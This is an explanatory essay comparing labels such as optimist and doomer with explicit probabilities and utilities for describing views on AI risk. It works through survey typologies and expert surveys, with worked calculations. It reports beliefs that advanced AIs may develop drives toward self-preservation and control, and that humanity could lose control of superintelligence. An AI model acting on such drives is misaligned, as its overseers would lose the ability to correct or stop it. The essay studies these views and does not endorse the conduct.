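# Measuring views on AI risk: labels such as optimist and pessimist compared with explicit probabilities and values

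## What a view on AI risk consists of

A person's stance on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of their beliefs about what will happen, the values they place on the possible outcomes, and the policies they favour. Few people set out their stance in full. Journalists, pollsters and AI researchers usually reduce it to a label, such as optimist or doomer, or to a number, most often the person's p(doom), which is their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

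Both kinds of shorthand appeared in the press in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

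Headline writers soon labeled Coxon a doomsayer (The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*) and a doomlord (Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*). These labels convey that Coxon is worried. Hubinger also expressed worry in the same exchange, so sorting people by their fears would group the two together, even though they acted differently. Coxon disliked the vocabulary and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "the word doom is kind of silly".

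A probability is available only for Hubinger. Coxon's posts, as Axios quoted them, don't include one, and neither does Axios' account of an interview with him the next day. Assuming that he shares Hubinger's 10% would be guesswork, since someone could write that AI "could kill us all" while putting the chance at 2% or 60%. Even if Coxon held the same figure as Hubinger, it could not explain why one of them left and the other did not.

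### The parts of a stance

Hubinger's figure covers one outcome, the death of all humans, over about ten years. The remaining probability might go mostly to a world of cured diseases, to one where people survive without any say in what happens, or to one much like today's. The figure also concerns AI that does not exist yet. According to NDTV, Hubinger rated the risk from present models as low and was worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. To know what someone expects, we need their probability for each outcome that matters, over a stated period and for a stated kind of AI. News coverage easily loses these details. Axios, for example, opened by saying the researchers were warning about "this decade", which fits Coxon's wording but not Hubinger's.

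How good or bad the outcomes of AI would be is a separate question from how likely they are. In the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), John Collison suggested that the big risk might be slowing AI down and missing out on the welfare it could bring. Amodei answered that members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later. Someone with that experience may put a very high value on getting good outcomes soon, but the experience is not evidence about how likely bad outcomes are.

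People also differ in their risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would go ahead. A 10% p(doom) can be lab shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* observes, but almost nobody would accept those odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. A researcher and an airline passenger could therefore agree on the 10% and still have different thresholds.

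A view on AI risk also includes beliefs about what an action would achieve, and these were probably the main difference between Coxon and the colleagues who stayed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, said companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. On this view, if one company holds back, someone worse will do the work instead. Coxon knew the argument and described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first". He seems to have doubted its premise, since he told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* concludes that Coxon found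 the reasoning too weak to keep working under and that Hubinger found it good enough. The claim about Hubinger is conjecture, because the closest the quoted reply comes to giving a reason is the remark that Anthropic "is trying its best".

Amodei, for his part, has said what he thinks delay would achieve. If a slowdown bought even an extra year or two, and developers used the time for alignment research, it could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, he wrote in a passage quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026). This is a claim about conditional probabilities, the chance of catastrophe given a slowdown and the chance given none. A single p(doom) averages over the two. Take someone who thinks the risk is 5% with a slowdown and 20% without one, and who gives a slowdown one chance in three:

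1/3 × 5% + 2/3 × 20% = 15%

Two people may both report a p(doom) of 15% but disagree about whether a slowdown would lower it. Only the person who thinks it would has a reason to campaign for one.

The last part is the policy a person favours. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Coxon had written that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Amodei's essay calls for "pacing" and says that this does not mean halting training. After comparing their texts, paddo (2026) judges in *I Agree With Jacob* that the two agree only on the diagnosis. This understates their agreement, because in an interview the same day, reported in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), Coxon called Amodei's proposal "great" and a substantial step towards the slowdown he wanted.

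A person's probability of catastrophe also doesn't determine which policies they support. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport doubts that agents built on language models can, on their own, become superintelligent or threaten humanity's existence. Newport nevertheless expects serious harm from agents that run for days without supervision and with access to hacking tools, wants the companies to stop developing them, and calls a proposed consumer boycott of Anthropic and OpenAI "a good start". Newport would presumably give a low p(doom), while some people who give much higher ones work at these companies.

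### Probability as degree of belief

A figure like Hubinger's expresses a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is that something will happen, on a scale from 0 (certain that it will not) to 1 (certain that it will). Nobody can calculate the chance of extinction by AI from past cases, as an insurer does for house fires. An urn with 100 balls, 10 of them red, gives the scale a concrete meaning. A person's degree of belief in an event is 0.1, or 10%, if the person finds the event exactly as likely as drawing a red ball. If the event seems more likely, the person replaces other balls with red ones until the two seem equally likely. Philosophers often use bets for the same purpose, but a bet on human extinction could not be settled if extinction happened.

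A person's degrees of belief must be consistent with each other. If a list of outcomes covers every possibility and no two can happen at once, their probabilities must add up to 1, so a person who gives 10% to extinction and 15% to some other catastrophe has 75% left for everything else. The rules of probability require only this consistency, so one person can give 1% to an outcome and another can give 99% to the same outcome without breaking them. Only evidence and argument can bring their estimates closer. "More than 10%" is less precise than a single number, since 11% and 70% both satisfy it.

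Some critics object to stating such numbers at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that stating a probability implies expertise. In Gold's view, laypeople and journalists who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic take it for an expert estimate, though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, gives a figure of 10% to 20%, but Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him telling CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

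These objections are strong against using the number to estimate the actual risk, but weaker against using it to describe what a person believes. Hubinger's 10% may be a poor guide to whether humanity survives and still a fair guide to what Hubinger believes, which is enough for describing a stance. However, a gut feeling may change with the wording of the question or the person's mood that week, and the number would then be an unreliable record of the belief too.

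### Extinction and disempowerment

Extinction means that no humans are left. Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, short of extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has since joined its board, distinguished between loss of control and death. If developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, Christiano wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and if that happens "most people could die". Christiano expects the loss of control under that condition but describes the deaths only as possible, and the death of most people would still fall short of extinction.

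Other speakers combine the outcomes. Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Speakers also use p(doom) for different events, which can make two figures look closer than they are. Nolan compares Hubinger's number with the 2022 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The typical respondent gave 5% to extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Nolan calls the second figure close to Hubinger's, but Hubinger's covers only everyone dying within ten years. Adding the chance of disempowerment to such a figure would make it larger.

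The distinction between extinction and disempowerment also affects how bad the outcome is. Disempowerment could take a much wider range of forms than extinction, from a comfortable life under machines that treat people kindly to a miserable one under machines that do not. Some people would readily choose the comfortable version over extinction, while others would consider any permanent loss of self-government nearly as bad as extinction.

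### Utility and expected value

Decision theorists give each outcome a utility, a number for how much the person concerned values it. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so only the relative sizes of the differences between utilities are meaningful. The expected value of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.

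Suppose that a person is thinking about whether a company should build superintelligence, and sees two possible results, extinction at 10% and a world free of most diseases at 90%. Let things staying as they are count as 0, the healthy world as 100 and extinction as −500. The expected value of building is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−500) = 90 − 50 = 40

which is better than 0, so this person would build. A second person accepts both probabilities but also counts the generations who would never be born, and puts extinction at −2,000. For that person the sum is 90 − 200 = −110, and building is a terrible idea. The first would go ahead at any risk of extinction up to about 17%, the second only up to about 5%. Their p(doom) is the same.

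Suppose a less careful rival will certainly build the same thing if this company holds back, with a 12% risk of extinction. Holding back is then worth 88 − 60 = 28 to the first person and 88 − 240 = −152 to the second, instead of 0 to both. Both now do better by building, including the second, who was strongly against it before. Their values and the 10% risk are the same as before, and only their belief about what the rival would do has changed. People who agree about the danger, as Coxon and Hubinger seem to, can therefore make opposite choices without either being irrational.

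People may not choose the option with the highest expected utility. Many prefer a safe option to a gamble with the same average result, and the strength of that preference is their risk attitude. On the standard theory, utilities should already reflect this caution, so a cautious person assigns extinction a lower utility. Other theorists think a person may reasonably be more cautious than their utilities imply. Either way, we cannot work out from a person's p(doom) alone how much risk they would accept.

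### Two ways of recording a stance

One can record a stance on AI risk as a category or as numbers. To record it as a category, a researcher draws up a typology, a fixed set of categories, and sorts people into it by their answers or public statements. Headline writers also sort people this way, but faster and less carefully. Categories are easy to remember, and people can be sorted into them without having stated any figure. Recording a stance as numbers requires elicitation, a procedure for getting people to state a probability or a value as a number, and some people decline. Scribner reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, regards any estimate of p(doom) as a wild guess and will say only that it is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Numbers can in principle cover every outcome and its utility, but in practice most people who give a number give only one, for the worst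 case.

Coxon's views may also have changed before he resigned. He left Anthropic only four months after joining, and told Axios that the breaking point was the combination of models becoming harder to monitor and the pressure to win. He may have come to think extinction was more likely. Or he may have thought it no more likely than before, but become less willing to take part or stopped believing that taking part helped. The label "doomsayer" fits all three explanations equally well. If anyone had asked him for his probabilities and values before and after the change, his answers could have shown which explanation was right.

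Choosing between the two methods raises three questions. What information is lost when people who differ in their probabilities, values or tolerance for risk share a label? How well does each method detect a change of mind, especially one too small to change a person's label? And do numbers work better, given that many of the people who supply them may never have thought in numbers before being asked?

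## How people are sorted into types

There are three main ways to sort people into types by their views on AI risk. Commentators name the camps they see in the debate, people choose labels for themselves, and researchers use algorithms to group survey respondents by their answers.

### Camps named by commentators

*Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people trying to do as much good as they can), divides experts into doomers, worriers and dismissers. Doomers think AI will almost certainly end in catastrophe and often put p(doom) above 95%. Worriers think it might end in catastrophe, for reasons that range from misuse by bad actors to humans losing control of the economy. Dismissers think the risk should have no influence on policy. The post's subtitle calls the scheme "very oversimplified".

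The worriers' p(doom) runs from less than 0.1% to more than 90%. They also disagree about policy. Some want to push ahead with research to develop alignment tools, and others think that pushing ahead endangers everybody. Knowing that someone is a worrier therefore doesn't help us much to work out what they expect or want. The dismissers differ more fundamentally, because they hold different kinds of view. Some have a belief about the future, that dangerous AI is very far off or that alignment will be easy. Others make a judgement about policy, granting that the problem may be big but thinking the proposed remedies are worse. A few have different values and would not much mind if AI replaced humanity, because they see it as the natural next step for intelligence. Someone in this last group could have the same p(doom) as a doomer.

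Readers of the post also disputed its account of the doomers. The post had attributed their confidence mainly to the idea that intelligence has a "secret sauce", and that an AI that acquires it will suddenly far surpass humans. A commenter pointed out that Connor Leahy, one of the post's two examples of a doomer, is worried because he thinks there is no secret sauce left to find, and more data and computing power will be enough. The writer agreed that people are usually doomers for one of two reasons, either because they believe in a secret sauce or because they believe very powerful AI is coming extremely soon.

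Academics also sort people into camps. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare proponents of existential risk, accelerationists who want AI developed without restraint, and critical AI scholars who stress present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. They represent each group with one text: a problem statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute. Using one text per camp makes the camps easy to compare, but may make them look more distinct than they are. People write manifestos to state a position forcefully, so someone with a p(doom) of 5% and mixed feelings about regulation is unlikely to write one.

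Some typologies use axes instead of a list. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) has a chart with two. The vertical axis is how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis is how seriously they take the bottlenecks that could slow that transformation, such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia.

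People at the top left expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Those at the bottom right treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. In medicine, for example, the first group may predict that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the second may reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves at the top right, where people would ask whether drug testing could be made faster. They think too few people work in that quadrant.

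Neither axis measures the probability of harm. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives at the top left, along with some of the industry's strongest critics. These critics also believe that capabilities will decide everything, so they focus on slowing them. Coxon would presumably be there too, with the executives he accuses of gambling with people's lives. An optimist–pessimist scale would separate many of these people and would not show the assumption they share.

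People who name camps often present their own position favourably, as Kapoor and colleagues do on their chart. Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three of their groups too deterministic and recommend a pragmatism that belongs to none of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) contrasts their view with both utopian and dystopian visions of AI. This pattern is a reason to check whether the people placed in a camp would recognise themselves in its description, though it doesn't make the categories wrong.

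### Labels people choose for themselves

Pollsters can avoid this problem by letting people describe themselves. YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 US adult citizens ten words for how they might feel about advances in AI and let them choose as many as they liked. The most common choice was "cautious" (54%), then "concerned" (47%), "skeptical" (38%) and "curious" (31%). "Hopeful" and "scared" each got 23%, and "excited" got 16%. The percentages for the ten words add up to 278, so respondents chose nearly three words on average. Someone who felt both hopeful and scared could choose both words, but would have to pick one side if asked whether they were an optimist or a pessimist.

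Self-description has its own weakness because each person decides what the words mean. Two people who call themselves cautious may have different dangers in mind, or different ideas of what caution requires. Some people also reject the labels on offer. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the other example of a doomer in the three-camps post, but he and Nate Soares call themselves "realists" in *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They ask readers to judge the arguments instead of anyone's temperament. But nearly everyone considers their own view realistic, and LeCun, who calls estimates of p(doom) wild guesses, could use the same word.

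### Groups found by an algorithm

A researcher can also look for groups in survey answers without deciding beforehand who belongs together. In cluster analysis, an algorithm treats each person's answers as a point in space and puts nearby points in the same group. Latent class analysis instead assumes that the population consists of a few hidden types, and that people of each type have their own probability of giving each answer. It estimates how common the types are and how people of each type tend to answer by finding the values that make the observed survey results most probable.

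Suppose that there are two types, worried people (30% of the population) and calm people (70%). Worried people have a 90% chance of saying that AI threatens jobs and an 80% chance of saying that they distrust it. For calm people the chances are 20% and 30%. If someone agrees with both statements, the model compares

worried: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216

calm: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.042

and gives a probability of 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.042), or about 84%, that this person is worried. Someone who agrees about jobs but does not distrust AI has only a 36% chance of being worried, so the researcher would count that person as calm. Real studies have more questions and more types, but the calculation is the same.

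*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) applied this method to 5,255 US adults whom the Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024. The paper shows that the method leaves many decisions to the analyst.

Rafe and colleagues chose nine questions. Six measured how concerned people were about bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs. The others covered whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether they thought regulation had gone far enough. None mentioned extinction or loss of control over AI, so the resulting types don't show who fears either. The choice of questions also affects which types can appear. Rafe and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study by Bao and others, who asked about benefits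 as well as risks and found five types: negative, ambivalent, tepid, ambiguous and indifferent.

Next they had to choose the number of types. Analysts usually consult the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2ℓ + p ln(n)

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model fits better, p is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and n is the number of respondents. A lower BIC is better, and the second term penalizes complexity. Rafe and colleagues tried one to seven types, and the BIC fell every time they added one. On this criterion alone, they should have chosen seven or tried eight. They stopped at four because the improvements had become smaller and because the smallest of five types would have contained only 1.5% of the sample, below the 5% they required. These reasons are sensible, but they have more to do with making the typology usable than with how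 many kinds of people exist.

Each respondent was assigned to the type with the highest probability. By the model's own estimate, these assignments are correct about 89% of the time. Like the multiplication above, this estimate assumes that, among people of the same type, the answer to one question is independent of the answers to the others. The data violated this assumption for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions, which Rafe and colleagues attribute largely to questions that shared a response format. If so, the grouping may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires, such as a habit of ticking "extremely concerned" several times in a row.

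Finally, Rafe and colleagues named the types Extreme Alarm (29.1% of adults), Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%), Moderate Skeptics (17.5%) and AI Ambivalent (10.6%). None of the questions measured pragmatism. The AI Ambivalent type is the least concerned of the four, the most trusting of AI and the most excited, with 44% of its members more excited than concerned. Another analyst could have called them optimists from the same figures. Rafe and colleagues defend the name by pointing out that the members' answers were widely spread and that few were wholly enthusiastic.

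These types may also not be really different kinds of people. The typical answer to the six questions about specific concerns is "somewhat concerned" for the Moderate Skeptics, "very concerned" for the Concerned Pragmatists and "extremely concerned" for Extreme Alarm. These types look a lot like sections of a single scale of concern, and one might expect the BIC to keep falling, as it does, if concern varied smoothly. Rafe and colleagues disagree and have some evidence. The Moderate Skeptics, rather than the most alarmed group, had the lowest opinion of AI's driving compared with human driving. The same four types also reappeared when the researchers left out any one of the nine questions.

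In *The UK AI Compass*, Stone (2026) used latent class analysis on a late-2025 YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults and found six "mindsets". The questions covered concern, excitement, trust, the pace of AI and who stands to gain from it.

| Mindset | Share of adults | Concerned about AI's future | Excited about it | Want strong laws | Have used AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 27% | 58% | 69% | 81% |
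| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 46% | 42% | 74% | 83% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 81% | 6% | 94% | 82% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 62% | 14% | 73% | 44% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 83% | 5% | 90% | 31% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% | under 1% | 96% | 52% |

Most Pragmatic Sceptics have used AI tools and most Disengaged Traditionalists have not, but a single question about concern would have grouped them together. Even among the Market Optimists, 69% want strong laws to make AI safe, so optimists don't necessarily oppose regulation.

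Stone's six groups come partly from an earlier American study, Diffusion's *California AI Compass*, which used cluster analysis on a survey of 1,400 Californians. Stone kept that study's structure but split its "Disengaged" group in two to capture differences in engagement and uncertainty. Stone reports choosing the final model by BIC and by how easy it was to interpret. Stone wrote for politicians and campaigners who want to know which messages will persuade whom, and groups that are easy to interpret are more useful to them than a slightly better fit.

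### Field's survey of AI experts

The types found among the public do little to explain why experts disagree on catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) put that question to people who work in AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, together with about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and participants in an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. About 10% replied, 111 people in all. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship, which Field had also attended.

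Respondents rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and were not asked for a probability on any of them. Field had drawn the statements from objections that AI researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews. Most respondents (77%) thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51% expected sufficiently advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. However, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, 35% that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and 42% that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

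Field then looked at which answers went together and found two worldviews. In the "AI as controllable tool" view, AIs will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves and researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who held the tool view tended to want AGI sooner. Those who wanted it soon, though not as fast as possible, gave the statement that people can switch AIs off an average of 3.4 out of 5, while those who never wanted AGI gave it 1.8.

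Field calls these worldviews clusters, and each is a group of correlated opinions. To find them, Field drew a network of the beliefs, with a line between any two whose correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25 (on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). No algorithm assigned people to groups, and one person can hold opinions from both clusters. At least 20% did, since 43% think catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% think researchers should be concerned about them. The two opinions are consistent for someone who, for example, puts the risk at 2% and thinks others put it at 20%. Sorting all 111 experts into tool people and agent people would therefore misdescribe them.

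The survey's best-known finding is that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. Field asked how well people knew four of these ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

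Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, more than from disagreeing with it. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, and the sample includes researchers recruited from a safety fellowship, who are worried and know the vocabulary.

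Field also gave each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the readings had an effect. Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust. However, only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

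The British results also make it unlikely that concern simply rises or falls with knowledge. Among Stone's three mindsets with the most experience of AI tools, the share of people who are concerned ranges from 27% to 81%. In the mindset with the lowest "AI literacy" score, the Disengaged Traditionalists, 83% were concerned. Like Field's measure, this score is based on people's own ratings of their familiarity, so it may partly measure confidence.

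### The case for labels and the dispute over words

Labels are quick and memorable, and they help to identify coalitions. Stone found that Alarmed Populists were split between Reform UK, a party of the right, and the Greens, a party of the left, yet almost all of them wanted strong laws on AI. A campaigner who looked only at party support would miss this alliance. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also uses survey data, from five countries, to identify "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians" as the people most likely to take civic action if campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs. Good labels, such as "tool" and "agent", can also hint at why someone's p(doom) is low or high, which the probability alone does not show.

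The words themselves are more controversial. Critics of "doomer" on forums about AI risk argue that it turns a belief into an identity, which people will defend when they could have revised the belief in response to new evidence. Outsiders use the word much more than the people it describes, and it reminds many people of the dismissive "boomer". People also disagree about what it means. One critic thought it meant someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, but got several different definitions after asking around at a party. These critics prefer "people who assign 80% or more to doom". They concede that not everyone means "doomer" as an insult, that writers on social media need a short term, and that groups sometimes adopt a mocking name until it no longer hurts.

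"AI pessimist" is the usual polite substitute, but some people object to that too. They point out that one person could be an optimist because they expect a treaty against superintelligence, and another because they expect AI to replace humanity and welcome the prospect. A self-described optimist replied that the distinction is simple, since optimists think AI will go well and pessimists think it will go badly. On this view, the proposed alternatives, such as calling the worried side "strategists", are just flattery. Most people do understand the words well enough to tell which way someone leans, but the words can mislead even about that. When LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, argued about extinction on Facebook, commentators called LeCun the optimist and Bengio the pessimist. But someone with a fairly low p(doom) could have made Bengio's argument. He told LeCun that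 the issue was prudence and not belief in any particular scenario, because nobody had given him a credible argument that powerful AI would be safe.

"Skeptic" is worse because it has two nearly opposite meanings. Field uses "AI risk skepticism" for doubt about the dangers of AGI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues likewise used "skeptical" for a group of participants in a forecasting study that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and "concerned" for a group that put it at 20%. But Stone's Pragmatic Sceptics are skeptical of AI itself, and 81% of them are concerned about its future. "AI risk skeptic" is therefore clearer than "AI skeptic".

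No published survey or questionnaire appears to sort people into exactly optimists, pessimists and the risk-tolerant. These are best treated as everyday labels, not separate categories, because they overlap. "Optimist" and "pessimist" usually describe what a person expects, while "risk-tolerant" describes how much danger they would accept. For example, someone who expects AI to go badly and still wants to build it is both a pessimist and risk-tolerant.

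## What a single label leaves out

"Optimist" and "pessimist" can have an exact meaning if people state probabilities for a range of outcomes. A net optimist is someone who gives good outcomes more total probability than bad ones, and a net pessimist does the reverse. The 2023 round of ESPAI collected such probabilities from thousands of AI researchers, so we can compare each label with the probabilities it summarizes.

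### The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. The survey team invited everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. The invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress, did not mention risk, and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work. The paper came out in October 2025, but the answers date from when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The team ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* described its results as "coming soon".

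Most of the questions went to random subsets of the respondents, but everyone had to answer the one about outcomes to continue. It asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning machines that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity: "extremely good" (for example, fast-growing human flourishing), "on balance good", neutral, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The answers are therefore conditional probabilities, and don't measure whether or when respondents expect such machines to arrive.

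Grace and colleagues analysed answers from 2,704 people, 68% of whom were net optimists. Yet 48% of the net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. In the whole sample, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

More than half of the respondents who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome were net optimists. Of the 68% of respondents who were net optimists, 48% gave it at least 5%, which is about 33% of all respondents. Across the whole sample, 58% gave it at least 5%.

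The label does carry some information. Among the other 32% of respondents, who were net pessimists or had equal totals for good and bad outcomes, nearly four in five gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Learning that a researcher is a net optimist should therefore lower our estimate of how worried they are, but we still wouldn't know whether they are in the half of net optimists who also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

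In 2023 the polling firm The Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". Grace and colleagues report that 72% were extremely or somewhat optimistic and 17% were pessimistic. The share of optimists is close to ESPAI's 68%, but because the professors gave only labels, their answers don't show how many of the optimists saw a 5% chance of catastrophe.

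AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that ESPAI greatly overcounted worried optimists because worried researchers were keener to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction. Only 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them little or very little gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Some groups were underrepresented, including women and people working in industry, so the exact percentages could be off by a few points, but the bias would have to be enormous to account for all the worried optimists.

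### Four imaginary respondents

Four invented people show how the label can mislead. Each has divided 100% among the five outcomes.

| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30% | 40% | 20% | 8% | 2% | Net optimist |
| Omar | 35% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 20% | Net optimist |
| Ines | 15% | 30% | 11% | 29% | 15% | Net optimist |
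| Paul | 15% | 29% | 11% | 30% | 15% | Net pessimist |

Ruth and Omar are both net optimists, but Omar thinks an extremely bad outcome is ten times as likely as Ruth does. Ines and Paul agree about almost everything, but Paul has moved one percentage point of probability from "on balance good" to "on balance bad", and that changes his label.

We can measure how far apart two people are by how much probability one of them would have to move to match the other. To calculate this, add up the differences between their five answers, ignoring the signs, and halve the total. For Ruth and Ines this gives

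(15 + 10 + 9 + 21 + 13) / 2 = 34 points

while for Ines and Paul it is 1 point. Ines shares a label with Ruth, who is 34 points away, and not with Paul, who is 1 point away.

The label also ignores how good or bad an outcome is. Someone who gave 51% to "on balance good" and 49% to "extremely bad" would count as a net optimist, although they think human extinction or something comparable is about as likely as not.

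A score can keep some of the information that a single label leaves out. In one chart, Grace and colleagues order respondents by a weighted sum of their probabilities instead of dividing them into two groups. Suppose the weights are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, from the best outcome to the worst. Ruth then scores 0.88, Omar 0.45, Ines 0.01 and Paul −0.01. Ines and Paul are now only 0.02 apart, while Ruth and Omar are 0.43 apart.

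However, someone has to choose the weights, which work like utilities. If we change the last weight to −10 because we think extinction is much worse than flourishing is good, Ruth's score is still positive, at 0.72, but Omar's falls to −1.15, close to Ines's −1.19 and Paul's −1.21. Whether Omar resembles Ruth or Paul depends on how bad extinction is, and respondents to ESPAI's question did not say how bad they thought it was.

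A label based only on the worst outcome would have the same problem with its boundary. If "worried" means giving at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, 58% of the researchers were worried. If it means at least 10%, 38% were. Even changing "at least 5%" to "more than 5%" would move at least 8% of the sample from worried to unworried, because the median answer was 5% and so no more than half can have given more.

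Group medians can mislead in a similar way. The median academic answers, from best outcome to worst, were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to only 75%. Each figure is the middle answer to one part of the question. No individual could have given all five, so together they don't describe a typical researcher.

### The cost of cutting a scale

Statisticians have studied what happens when researchers turn a scale into two groups. The usual method is a median split, which puts everyone above the middle value in a "high" group and everyone else in a "low" group. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, give the cost for a trait that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). Splitting the trait multiplies its correlation with anything else by

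d = h / √(pq)

where p and q are the shares of people on either side of the cut and h is the height of the bell curve at that point. For a median split, p and q are both 0.5 and h is 0.399, so d is about 0.80. A correlation of 0.40 between a person's view of the danger and their support for a pause in AI development would shrink to 0.32.

The loss grows as the groups become less equal in size. With ESPAI's split of 68% and 32%, d would be about 0.77. If a researcher called the most worried tenth "doomers" and compared them with everyone else, d would be 0.58, and the correlation of 0.40 would shrink to 0.23. Someone could then wrongly conclude that beliefs about the danger have little to do with support for a pause, because the label discarded most of the information about those beliefs.

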